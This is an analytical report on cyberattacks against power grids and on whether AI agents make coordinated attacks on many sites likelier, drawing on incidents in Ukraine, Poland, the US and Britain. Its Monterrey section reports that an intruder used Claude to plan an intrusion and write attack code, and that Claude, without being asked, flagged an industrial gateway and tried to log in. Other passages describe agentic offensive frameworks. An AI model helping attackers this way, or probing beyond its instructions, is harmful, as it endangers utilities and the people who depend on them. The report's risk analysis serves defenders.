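On February 24, 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled a satellite internet network that Ukraine's armed forces used. The German manufacturer Enercon used the same network to monitor wind turbines, and it lost contact with about 5,800 of them, which had a combined capacity of roughly 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept generating under their own automatic controls. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia for the attack. The turbines do not seem to have been the target, but the incident is a clear example of a common-cause failure. They stood at sites across central Europe, and a map of the power grid would not have shown that they all relied on the same satellite network.

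In April, Ukraine's computer emergency response team and the Slovak security company ESET stopped an attack on a regional power company, which both attributed to Sandworm. Farid Safarov, a deputy energy minister, said two million people would have lost power if it had succeeded. No one can check that number, and a government at war has reasons to give a high one.

Sandworm caused an outage on October 10, 2022, according to *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (2023) by Mandiant, a Google-owned security company. Mandiant didn't identify the victim or say how many people lost power. On the same day, Russia fired missiles at infrastructure across the country. Prime Minister Denys Shmyhal said in November that the strikes had disabled almost half of Ukraine's energy system, and no publicly known cyberattack has come close to that. The missiles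 violated the planning assumption about the number of sites affected far more than Sandworm ever has. It is also hard to tell how much the intrusion contributed, because an outage of a few hours would barely stand out amid that destruction.

### Poland, December 2025

On December 29, 2025, during snowstorms and hard frost, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer-incident team, published the official account a month later. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) describes the aim as purely destructive and compares the attacks to arson.

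The attacks had modest effects. At the farms, the attackers damaged devices that the distribution company needed to monitor and control the sites remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the large heat-and-power plant, security software blocked a program designed to destroy data, and the plant kept supplying heat.

Nothing more was public until August, when CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a second, smaller heat-and-power plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system there, interrupting the joint production of heat and electricity. The plant's operators reacted quickly, the outage was short, and residents kept their heating. For more than six months, the published record had therefore left out the only part of the campaign known to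 have stopped a generator. Accounts of the other incidents in the table may also be incomplete.

The farms kept generating, so a conventional planning study would have had no loss to simulate. But the distribution company lost its ability to monitor and switch more than 30 sites. None of the North American planning categories, P0 to P7, covers that situation. N-1-1 planning depends on operators keeping that ability, because the adjustments between the first loss and the second are mostly instructions from a control room.

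The assumption that failures are independent also did not hold, because more than 30 remote links would almost never all fail on the same day if their failures were unrelated.

The Polish case can reasonably be seen as a success for the defenders. The attackers picked a cold week and reached dozens of sites on the same day, but caused no blackout. Wind and solar farms don't need constant instructions, so they could keep running on their own, as the Enercon turbines had. The second plant had people on site who knew what to do when a turbine stopped. But the attackers did damage equipment at the farms, and the public evidence doesn't show whether they failed to stop generation there or never tried.

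Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska pointed to a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, because the servers and other infrastructure used in the attack closely matched that group's. *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) links the group to the FSB, Russia's security service. According to the Wikipedia article *2025 cyberattack on Polish power grid*, ESET and Dragos blamed Sandworm, though ESET had only medium confidence.

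All of these attributions point to the Russian state, but which group was responsible matters for estimating *c*, the chance that something removes many components together. CERT Polska noted that nobody had publicly described a destructive attack by Berserk Bear before. If its attribution is correct, a second Russian group has taken up sabotage. If ESET and Dragos are correct, a group that had already attacked Ukraine's grid has now attacked a NATO country.

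### Incidents linked to Iran, 2026

The United States began airstrikes on Iran in February 2026. In April, the FBI and six other US agencies issued a joint warning, updated in July, about attacks on industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) blames a group affiliated with the Iranian state for disrupting controllers at government facilities, water utilities and energy companies since at least March. The intruders also altered the data on operators' screens, which made it harder for operators to see what their equipment was doing.

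The agencies reported operational disruption and financial loss in "a few cases". In an earlier campaign, which began in November 2023, a group called CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 devices. The FBI and its partners tie that group to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. *US Warns of Iran-Linked Cyber Hacks on Water, Energy Systems* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) noted that the April warning did not specify where the new attacks were taking place. NERC said it was monitoring the grid, according to *Iranian hackers target the U.S. power grid, federal cyber security agency warns* (Jaffe, 2026).

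The widest of the summer's attacks hit water utilities. On July 28, officials in Minnesota announced attacks on treatment plants in more than 30 communities. ComplexDiscovery's *Four days offline, and a threshold already under review* notes that one of the towns, Braham, has around 1,700 residents. At least a dozen states reported similar attacks. Investigators suspected hackers backed by Iran, but as of late August no agency had formally attributed the attacks.

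The Minnesota case involved waterworks, but it shows that many small utilities can be attacked in the same period, which the North American planning rules largely leave out. The comparison with power grids is limited because small waterworks mostly operate separately, so a failure at one mainly affects its own town. Generators on one grid share a frequency, so the effects of losing several add up, although the rest of the grid can also make up for the losses.

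In the same month, someone shut down a small British generator. *The Telegraph* first reported it on August 22, and *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026) describes which parts of the story the government had confirmed. A spokesperson acknowledged an incident at "a small-scale energy generator" and said the wider energy system had never been at risk. The claims that the plant was offline for four days and that hackers affiliated with Iran were responsible come from newspapers. The government has not formally blamed anyone, and officials wouldn't identify the site. Michael Shanks, the energy minister, wrote that "nobody lost power" and called the generator "tiny".

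The *Financial Times* described the site as a peaker, a plant that runs only when demand is high or other supply is short. Many British peakers run only a few hours a week. A plant that normally ran five hours a week would have missed, on average, about three hours of generation in four days. For the grid this was an ordinary single loss, and N-1 planning routinely covers much larger ones.

*Suspected Iran-Linked Cyberattack Shuts UK Power Generator for Four Days* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that staff worked for four days to bring the plant back. In *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026), James Griffiths, a former adviser at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said this might count as quick, depending on the scale of the attack. In *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack* (Greig, 2026), Markus Mueller of the security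 company Nozomi Networks called the incident a "major escalation" from the attacks on water utilities, because someone who understood such a plant could do real damage there. The same article reports new US sanctions on at least six Iranians over intrusions and thefts on behalf of Iran's intelligence ministry, but the US Treasury did not connect the men to the British plant.

The incident also exposed a gap in mandatory reporting. According to ComplexDiscovery, British cyber rules cover electricity generation only when a company and its affiliates together have at least 2 gigawatts of capacity, although a company that supplies more than 250,000 customers can qualify separately. Covered companies must report an incident only if it significantly disrupts the service. An unnamed government source told *The Telegraph* that the generator was far below the size at which reporting becomes compulsory.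 The National Cyber Security Centre had apparently received no outage report from any regulated power station operator, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). Other accounts mention a report to the centre, which would be consistent if the owner was outside the rules and reported voluntarily.

Like North America's low-impact ratings, the British thresholds don't account for several small plants with different owners failing together, so a string of such incidents might not trigger any compulsory reports. In a British consultation that closed before the story broke, 19 of 49 respondents wanted to change the generation threshold. The government has promised to assess the thresholds by the end of 2027.

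The campaign has continued. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reported on December 4 that the security company Palo Alto Networks had found CyberAv3ngers attacking industrial control systems in the American and British water and energy sectors. The company said the group used to deface the computers that staff use for monitoring and now sabotages computers used for safety processes. Safety systems shut a machine down before it damages itself or hurts someone, so a group that interferes with them may cause longer-lasting harm than any of the cyber cases in the table.

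### Restoring power by hand

People on site did much of the recovery work. Ukrainian crews closed breakers at the substations, and Polish operators dealt with a stopped turbine. They could do this because high-voltage equipment usually has local controls that work without the control room. Local controls are slower to use than remote ones, but an intruder in a computer network can't easily stop people from using them.

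Ukraine may have been unusually good at restoring power by hand. In *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid* (*Wired*, 2016), Kim Zetter reported that many American control systems lacked manual backups, so recovery could be harder in the United States. Many newer sites, such as solar farms, have no permanent staff, so someone has to drive there, and one contractor may look after sites over a wide area.

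Recovery also takes longer when more sites are attacked. Suppose a company has ten crews and each needs 90 minutes to reach a substation, check it and switch it back on. They can restore 30 substations in four and a half hours, which is close to what happened in Ukraine in 2015. With 300 substations, the same crews would need 45 hours without a break. Companies can borrow crews from neighbouring companies, as they do after storms, but that works less well if those companies are under attack too.

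In Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, crews also had a working grid to reconnect to, whereas engineers in Spain and Portugal had to restart theirs after the accidental collapse of April 2025. Restarting is slower because operators have to bring up a few power stations first, then add customers in small blocks to keep supply and demand equal. No known cyberattack has required a restart, so the quick Ukrainian recoveries are weak evidence of how long one would take after an attack.

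Hand switching also depends on equipment that still works. On December 3, 2022, gunfire damaged two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 Duke Energy customers lost power. Crews had to repair or replace the damaged equipment, and the last customers got power back on December 7. If the average customer was without power for two days, which is probably an underestimate, the outage totaled about 2.2 million customer-hours. The 2015 cyberattack on three Ukrainian companies cut off five times as many customers, but even if all of them had waited the full six hours, the total would have been 1.35 million. The Moore County attack therefore probably caused more customer-hours of lost power.

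## The case that AI agents make coordinated attacks likelier

The intruders who cut off power in Ukraine in December 2015 had probably been inside the networks of three power companies for at least six months. They needed to understand both office computers and control-room software, and they needed enough people to work on all three companies at once. Few organisations outside governments could put together such a team. The case for expecting more coordinated attacks starts from this shortage of people. AI agents can supply some of the labour and knowledge, and one person can run many agents at the same time.

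Some of those who make this case have run security at power companies. At a briefing for reporters in October, Steve Swick, a former top security executive at the utility American Electric Power, said, "It's a clock that is moving faster than we've ever seen" (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*). The briefing covered research by the security company Frenos, which had found that some AI models can plan attacks on industrial systems. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, said that "AI doesn't have the problem with patience". Security companies have a financial interest in such warnings, but British and American government agencies, which have nothing to sell, have issued similar ones.

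### Labour and patience

To disrupt ten sites on the same day, an intruder needs working access to all ten at once. Access doesn't last, because staff change passwords, replace old machines and sometimes notice the intruder. Suppose a small team gets into one new site a month and loses a tenth of the sites it holds each month. Its total approaches ten but never passes it, because at ten sites the monthly loss would equal the monthly gain. Even reaching nine takes the team almost two years.

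If agents let the same team get into ten sites a month, the ceiling rises to 100, and the team has its first ten within a month. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why labour matters much more for a coordinated attack than for an attack on one site. The advantage would shrink if the agents were so conspicuous that defenders evicted them from half the sites each month, which would lower the ceiling to 20.

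Attackers may also have more freedom to use agents than defenders do, at least for now. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported this argument from Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). An intruder loses little if an agent makes a mistake on somebody else's computer. A utility that lets an agent change settings in a substation could black out its own customers, so it will want people to check each step, which is slow.

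### Skill and the number of capable groups

States are behind most of the serious activity today. In a lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said his agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting companies in the year to May 2026. The agency believed that about 75% had links to states (RUSI, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*). That leaves roughly 50 incidents in the UK that year with no suspected state involvement.

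AI could make the groups behind such incidents more dangerous. Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's Cyber Division, said that many criminal groups now have "nation-state-type capabilities" because they use generative AI, according to the security news site ThreatBeat. He was speaking of hacking in general, so his remark is better evidence that AI helps criminals break into a ministry's email than that it helps them disrupt a power station, which takes different skills.

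Agents have also broken into real organisations with little human help. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin noted that most of these break-ins relied on basic methods. That makes them less technically impressive, but such methods are often enough against a small utility that can't afford its own security staff.

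When each capable group is unlikely to act, the chance of an attack depends heavily on how many such groups there are. If five groups could carry out a coordinated attack on a grid, and each had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 5%. With 50 such groups it would be nearly 40%, even though each group was no more likely to attack.

This calculation assumes that the new groups are as willing to attack as the old ones, which is doubtful. Extortionists want to be paid, and a regional blackout would bring them far more police attention than money. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. But smaller groups may lack some of the reasons states have for restraint, such as fear of retaliation. Gunmen with no known state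 backing have attacked American substations, so some people outside governments seem willing to cause a blackout.

A group might cause the effects of a coordinated attack without intending to. Industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic or commands, and Sabin noted that an unsuccessful attack could still disrupt essential operations. One such accident would usually be a single loss, which N-1 planning already covers. Several on the same day would be a larger problem, and they are more plausible when one person can set agents working on dozens of sites at once.

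### One flaw at many sites

AI can also search software for vulnerabilities, flaws that let an intruder do something the software's makers never intended. In an earlier assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC expected AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of such flaws to be the most significant development in AI and cyber security. On a power grid, the danger is greatest where many sites share one product, because a single flaw can then lead to a common-cause failure.

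Suppose that, at any given time, an attacker has a 5% chance of knowing a usable flaw in the control software at each of 30 small power plants. On average, 1.5 plants are exposed. If the plants all use different, unrelated products, the chance that ten or more are exposed at once is about one in a million. If they all use the same product, the average is still 1.5, but there is a 5% chance that all 30 are exposed at once.

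Now suppose AI doubles the chance of finding a flaw in each product to 10%. If the plants use 30 different products, the chance that ten or more are exposed rises steeply, but only to about one in 2,200. That chance is one in ten if they all share one product. Better flaw-finding raises the risk in both cases, but only the shared product makes simultaneous exposure likely enough to worry a grid planner.

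Exposure is still several steps short of a blackout. Some operators will have set up the same product differently or cut it off from outside networks, and an intruder who gets in still has to do something that affects the supply of electricity. But these barriers depend on how each company runs its sites, and when companies buy the same product, the grid loses the protection it got from using a variety of products.

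AI has clearly sped up the search for security flaws. When Horne launched the NCSC's annual review on November 3, he said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month. The kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on most of the world's servers and on many industrial devices. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also describes Project DROMOS, a test of AI on the British government's own networks. Officials planned a four-week pilot, then extended it to live systems, where it found hundreds of potential security issues, some critical.

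The Linux figure needs some care because the project counts almost any bug fix that might affect security as a vulnerability. By that standard, it was already listing a few hundred a month in 2024. Many would be useless to an attacker, and Horne did not say how many of October's fixes began with an AI discovery. The results from DROMOS were "potential" issues, and some may turn out to be harmless.

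These numbers also come from general-purpose software and government networks, so they don't measure how many flaws AI has found in protective relays or power station controllers. Far fewer researchers have examined industrial software, so it may contain more undiscovered flaws that are easy to find. But models are also trained on less of it, and researchers often need the physical device to confirm a suspected flaw.

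All the flaws in Horne's figures for technology companies and Linux have been fixed, but a fix protects only those who install it, and releasing it reveals the flaw to everyone else. In its assessment to 2027, the NCSC considered it almost certain that AI would help attackers exploit known flaws in systems whose owners had not updated them. Power companies can be slow to update, partly because testing and changing equipment may interrupt supply.

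The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, expected flaws to be found and exploited at scale when "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals" use AI tools. If he is right, AI so far mainly helps capable groups find flaws more productively and doesn't yet make the work easy for everyone. That would still raise the risk of a coordinated attack, since those groups are the most likely to attempt one, but it would not produce the tenfold growth in their number that the calculation above assumed.

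### The intrusion in Monterrey

The best public evidence of how an intruder has used AI near industrial equipment comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone broke into several government organisations there and stole large amounts of official data and civilian records. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign and asked Dragos to help with one victim, the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey metropolitan area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, published in May 2026, draws on more than 350 recovered items, most of them attack programs written by AI.

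The intruder used two sets of commercial models. OpenAI's GPT models analysed the collected data and wrote up results in Spanish. Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work, including planning the intrusion, writing the software for it and revising that software when something failed. Dragos estimated that this cut development time from days or weeks to hours.

In January the intruder got into the utility's office network and told Claude to gather information about it. Dragos found no sign that the intruder had set out to reach industrial systems or knew much about them. Within hours of gaining access, Claude had identified one server as a gateway to the utility's operational technology and rated it an important target, though no one had told it to look for a gateway. It then researched the product and tried to log in. The attempts failed, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the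 intruder had breached industrial systems.

This incident matters to the argument about skill because somebody who came for data ended up trying to enter a control system. Criminals often break into companies' office networks to steal files or demand a ransom, and many wouldn't recognise an industrial gateway if they saw one. If AI models routinely identify these gateways for them, some ordinary break-ins will become attempts on physical equipment, and the number of attempts could grow even if nobody new decides to attack a utility.

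The case is much weaker evidence that AI can cause physical disruption. A login page stopped the attempt, so it is unknown whether Claude could have helped an attacker who got past it. An experienced human intruder would probably have recognised the gateway too, though Dragos thought this would normally take considerably longer. The techniques were already public, and Dragos concluded that current models gave attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems.

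Dragos sells security monitoring for industrial networks, so its advice that utilities need more monitoring serves its business. Its main conclusion is more credible because it doesn't help sales. Dragos wrote that some public discussion had amplified "fear and hype" and that its investigations had not found attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, although it could easily have used Monterrey to promote its products. But the finding dates from May, and attackers have since gained better models and ready-made software for using them.

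### The warnings of autumn 2026

The Monterrey intruder had Claude build much of the attack software during the break-in. By autumn, other attackers could download an agentic offensive framework, which is software that gives an AI agent a goal and a set of hacking tools, then lets it choose its own steps, often against many targets in parallel. Developers made these frameworks so that security teams could test their own defences. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that attackers began using one free framework within weeks of its release in July.

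GitHub, the website that hosted the framework, removed it on October 8, but copies kept spreading. A count from June to late November found 8,427 publicly visible control panels for the framework, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Researchers and security testers run some of these panels, so the figure is not a count of attackers. But it does show that a takedown achieves little once people have copies, which is also true for open-weight models.

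British officials changed their assessment over the same weeks. In September, and again at the launch of the annual review on November 3, they had not seen attacks increase in line with the surge in newly found flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving these frameworks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It found the frameworks faster and more thorough than people working without them, and cheap to run on a large scale.

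Some of the rise in attacks that use AI must come from existing groups switching tools, so the total number of attacks may not have risen. The NCSC published no count that would separate these attacks from additional ones, and its warning was not specifically about electricity. It also said that the weaknesses involved were not new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

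The agency added that the frameworks are noisy, meaning they generate a lot of activity that defenders can detect. This is a serious handicap in a coordinated attack, because the attacker has to stay hidden at many sites until the day of the attack. Noise matters much less to a thief who copies files and leaves within hours. The NCSC warned, however, that future frameworks may be designed for stealth.

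In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such frameworks, some of them at critical infrastructure organisations. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) agrees with the NCSC that the techniques are old, but says attackers now work faster, target more organisations and try a greater variety of attack paths. This is close to an official statement of the argument about labour. The document does not say how many of the incidents were successful break-ins. Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026) reports that CISA declined to say how many federal agencies the incidents had affected.

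The FBI followed on December 5 with a warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, noted that the bureau did not name the agencies attacked or the groups responsible. In American policy, "critical infrastructure" includes banks, hospitals and food producers as well as power companies. The warning listed energy as one of ten sectors that attackers had targeted with the free framework since at least August, but the FBI did not mention any effect on electricity supply.

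Security companies' figures for individual campaigns give a better idea of scale. CrowdStrike found that a China-based group used the framework in October against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, and planted malicious software at nine of them. Microsoft described a separate campaign by a group aligned with the Chinese state, whose agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts. In several cases, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

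A success rate of nine in 200 is below 5%, and a human team that failed so often would probably have chosen its targets more carefully. An attacker using agents loses very little with each failure, so even a low rate can leave the attacker inside many organisations at once. Planners ordinarily study the loss of far fewer than nine power stations at the same time. But the known victims of these campaigns lost control of office or cloud systems, where an intruder can steal data straight away. An attacker who wanted to disrupt nine power stations would still have to reach the equipment at each one and make it do something harmful. The Hacker News also notes that people chose the targets and supervised the agents in every campaign documented so far.

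In its annual review, the NCSC called it "highly likely" (roughly 80 to 90% in British intelligence assessments) that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. It also expected China and Russia to be using AI routinely in their cyber operations by then. The first forecast does not predict a coordinated attack on a grid, since ransomware at one water company would fulfil it. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC told organisations on December 1 to reassess their risk, after two AI models had solved the hardest cyber range (a simulated network for testing hacking skills) built by Britain's AI Security Institute.

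As of early December 2026, no AI agent was publicly known to have caused a blackout. That is weak evidence against the argument, because the framework behind many of the autumn's attacks had been available for only about five months. The 2015 attackers in Ukraine needed at least six months to prepare, so a group that started in July and worked at their pace would not be ready until January. But agents are supposed to make such preparations much faster, and if they do, each further month without such a blackout is stronger evidence against the argument.

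## The case that attackers still lack physical know-how

Some people doubt that AI agents have made coordinated attacks on power grids much more likely, because they think agents help mostly with breaking in. To cause a blackout, an intruder in a company's office network must still reach the operational technology, understand the equipment it controls and interrupt supply at enough sites that the rest of the grid can't make up the loss. In the skeptics' view, these steps take engineering knowledge that few attackers have ever had.

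Robert M. Lee, the head of Dragos, told a US Senate committee that industrial control systems are specialised computers that "interact with physics". The result of a command to a power station depends on the machine that receives it, what that machine is doing at the time and which safety devices surround it, whereas copying a file has much the same result on any office computer. Green, Krotofil and Abbasi noted in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* that people had described attacks on such systems as "both easy and impossible". Both descriptions can be right, because upsetting a controller may be easy while getting a chosen physical result from it is very hard.

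### Attacks on industry in early 2026

Kaspersky ICS CERT, the industrial systems research team at the Russian security company Kaspersky, reviews published research on attacks every quarter. Its *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) has 42 entries. Most describe spying, theft or extortion through ordinary office computers, and only five are labeled as attacks on control systems.

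Four of those five did little known physical harm. Intruders tampered with gauges on fuel tanks in the United States. Unknown attackers probed more than 14,000 internet addresses of industrial controllers in 70 countries, and nobody measured the effects. The Iranian-affiliated campaign against American controllers, which the FBI and its partners described, caused disruption in a few cases. ZionSiphon, a program written to sabotage Israeli water plants, contained a mistake that made it delete itself.

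The fifth attack destroyed refrigeration compressors at an Israeli food producer, and engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. Kaspersky ICS CERT said the attackers had a considerable understanding of industrial refrigeration, but that many other recent attempts on industrial equipment looked "either timid, lazy, or clumsy".

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues from the same roundup that the attacker's understanding of the machinery distinguished the damaging cases from the rest more than nationality or motive did. Many people want to wreck a plant, but learning how takes years of work in the industry.

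This reading is plausible, though one destroyed refrigeration system is little evidence for it. ZionSiphon is also a doubtful example. The program was unfinished, but an ordinary programming error unrelated to water treatment disabled it. AI models are good at catching such errors, so the next group to write a similar program may avoid them.

Roundups of this kind also miss attackers nobody has detected. The same issue covers fast16, a sabotage program from 2005 that secretly falsified engineering simulations, including simulations of nuclear explosions. Its developers clearly understood the physics. Researchers published the first account of it about 20 years later. The roundup is therefore better evidence that most known attackers lack physical know-how than that all capable attackers do.

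### Protection devices and staff

An intruder who gains control of a device on the grid usually controls only one component. In the earlier example of three lines feeding a city, opening a breaker on one line would cause the loss that the planner had prepared for. Protective relays and the safety systems on generators also act on their own measurements, without waiting for the control room, so a false command doesn't necessarily put a machine in danger.

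Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity* (2026), a separate review of incidents that victims or governments have confirmed, includes an attack on a Swedish thermal power plant in spring 2025. Sweden's minister for civil defence said the attack failed because of the plant's built-in protection. He did not name the plant, and without technical details outsiders can't tell whether the protection was in the machinery or in the computers.

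The same overview describes a ransomware attack on a control server at the water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota, in March 2026. Staff ran the plant by hand for about 16 hours until they had a replacement server, and the city said the water stayed safe throughout. Crews in Ukraine also restored power by hand in 2015 and 2016.

But protection devices mainly exist to save equipment. When a generator shuts itself down unharmed, its owner can usually restart it soon, but until then the grid is missing as much power as if the generator had broken. If many generators shut down at once, customers could lose power even though every protection device worked correctly.

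Stopping a system also takes much less knowledge than breaking it. In April 2026, a student in Taiwan halted four high-speed trains for 48 minutes by setting off a false alarm, according to local media reports cited by Kaspersky. He didn't need to know how to damage a train, because the railway's own emergency procedures stopped the trains.

Attacks on grids show a similar pattern. In 2015, attackers in Ukraine cut off customers' power, which control rooms do as part of their normal work. The following year, if Joe Slowik's reading of the software is right, the same group tried to do lasting damage to equipment and failed. Lack of physical know-how is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that attackers could cause an outage lasting weeks than one lasting hours.

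### Different equipment at different sites

Two power stations of the same size may have been built 30 years apart by different manufacturers, and their owners have usually modified them since. Some of the oldest controls have no network connection. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a brief by Cary and Cebul for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives this variety as a reason industrial systems are hard to attack. Each system has its own structure, and many communicate in proprietary formats.

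Variety in equipment matters most when an attacker wants to disrupt many sites at once. NERC judges that unrelated flaws are unlikely to allow this, which is reasonable partly because each site takes time to learn. If an attacker's engineer needs two months to understand one power station well enough to disrupt it, ten stations with unrelated equipment would take 20 months. By then, some owners would have replaced the equipment the engineer studied first.

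If the ten stations share a design, and checking each of the other nine takes only a week, the whole job shrinks to about four months. If an AI agent cut the two months needed to learn a new station to one week, even ten unrelated stations would take only ten weeks. The numbers are made up, but they show that the protection that variety gives depends on how long an attacker needs to learn each new site, and AI might reduce that time.

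The variety of grid equipment is also shrinking, with or without AI. A manufacturer of wind turbines or solar equipment sells the same controller to hundreds of sites. When wind and solar plants replace a few large power stations, an attacker may have fewer designs to learn, even though there are more sites. NERC thought that a compromised generator manufacturer, software vendor or relay maker could threaten the grid as seriously as a compromised control centre.

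It is often unclear how standardised the equipment in a particular region is. NERC suggested that planners survey which manufacturers' equipment operates in their areas and how much generation each accounts for. A region where one manufacturer supplies 60% of the wind capacity is much less protected by variety than its number of wind farms would suggest.

Utilities have good reasons to standardise. Staff can learn one system properly, keep fewer spare parts and install one tested fix everywhere. A mixed fleet makes a simultaneous attack harder, but it may contain old devices that nobody on the staff fully understands, which gives an intruder more chances to get in somewhere.

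### What a model could supply

Alspach (2026) reported in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* that hackers have often been discouraged from attacking industrial systems by the expertise and effort required. The security specialists he interviewed believe AI is lowering that barrier. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* quotes another specialist, Thielemann, who worries that AI can read publicly available technical drawings and process manuals, allowing "anyone determined enough" to learn how a process is controlled.

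Kaspersky's researchers likewise wrote that the day was "not far off" when AI would make up the difference between today's ordinary attackers and the experts of the past. They argue that public models are accumulating knowledge because industrial companies increasingly use them for engineering work. This is questionable, since the big AI developers generally say that they don't train on business customers' data by default. Textbooks, manuals and standards are a more likely source, and models have already learned from a great many of them.

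The intrusion in Monterrey did not test whether Claude could give attackers the physical know-how to damage a waterworks. Help Net Security argues that Claude supplied the scarce expertise when it recognised an industrial gateway and told the intruder why it mattered, but recognising a gateway takes knowledge of computer networks. The attackers at the Israeli food plant had physical know-how, because they knew what would destroy a compressor.

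Laboratory work since then suggests that lack of know-how is becoming less of an obstacle. Sabin reported that three of the ten models Frenos tested produced successful attack plans in roughly 90% of attempts. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes agents that moved physical equipment in an isolated laboratory run by the consulting firm Booz Allen. Sceptics can reply that a plan is not an attack and that a laboratory is much smaller than a grid, but they can no longer assume that models will be unable to operate unfamiliar industrial equipment.

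However, general knowledge only partly prepares an attacker. A model may be able to explain how steam turbines work but not how a particular turbine is set up, because that information is in the owner's private files and the staff's memories. Even engineers with all the drawings spend weeks testing a new power station before they trust it. An attacker can't openly rehearse on someone else's station, and a failed attempt may alert the owner.

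Some states are already trying to gain this know-how without relying on AI. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* describes Dragos' finding that several state-aligned groups spent part of 2025 studying how their victims' physical processes worked. Such groups steal documents that an AI agent could sort through much faster than a person could. Cary and Cebul, writing before the current generation of AI agents, expected that modelling an industrial process with machine learning would reduce failed attacks by advanced groups and "make the good attackers better". Groups that already have the access and the documents are likely to benefit most.

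Other barriers would remain even if every attacker had a first-rate power engineer. After a line was lost, its flow would still spread to other lines, and generators elsewhere would still raise their output. An attacker would have to cause a loss larger than the network could absorb at that moment, which depends on demand, spare capacity and which equipment is already out for repair. These limits come from physics and planners' margins, and better software doesn't enlarge the effect of losing one small plant. But they limit only the damage per site, so they protect the grid less if agents let an attacker reach many more sites.

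Varied equipment and trained staff help protect the grid, and both depend on what utilities buy and whom they employ, not on physics or attackers' lack of skill. A utility that replaces five kinds of controller with one, or leaves its stations unstaffed, loses some of this protection even if attackers learn nothing new.

### Reasons to hold back

An attacker must also want to cause a blackout. The states with the most know-how also have the most to lose, because a major attack on another country's grid could bring sanctions, a cyberattack in return or a military response. AI can make an attack easier, but it doesn't make a government less afraid of retaliation, so it adds little for a state that has had the means for years and has chosen not to use them.

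China is the usual example. In *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure*, written testimony to a House subcommittee, Krejsa (2025) stated that Chinese hackers "have already infiltrated our aging infrastructure". No one has publicly traced an American blackout to them. That could mean China is saving its access for a war, or that its hackers got in but couldn't do much with what they found.

The sceptics have two explanations for why there have been so few serious attacks, fear of retaliation and lack of skill. If one of them explains the small number of attacks, that number is little evidence for the other. An AI that supplied the skill would be more dangerous if lack of skill, rather than fear, has been preventing attacks.

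Groups outside governments, by contrast, often have plenty of will to attack but less ability. DomainTools' *The Pro-Iran Hacktivist Ecosystem 2026* (2026) concludes that the network of pro-Iranian activist hackers matters more for its scale, coordination and visibility than for any proven advanced skill. Such groups also have less to fear from retaliation, so deterrence offers the least reassurance about them, and their behaviour could change most if AI makes know-how easy to acquire.

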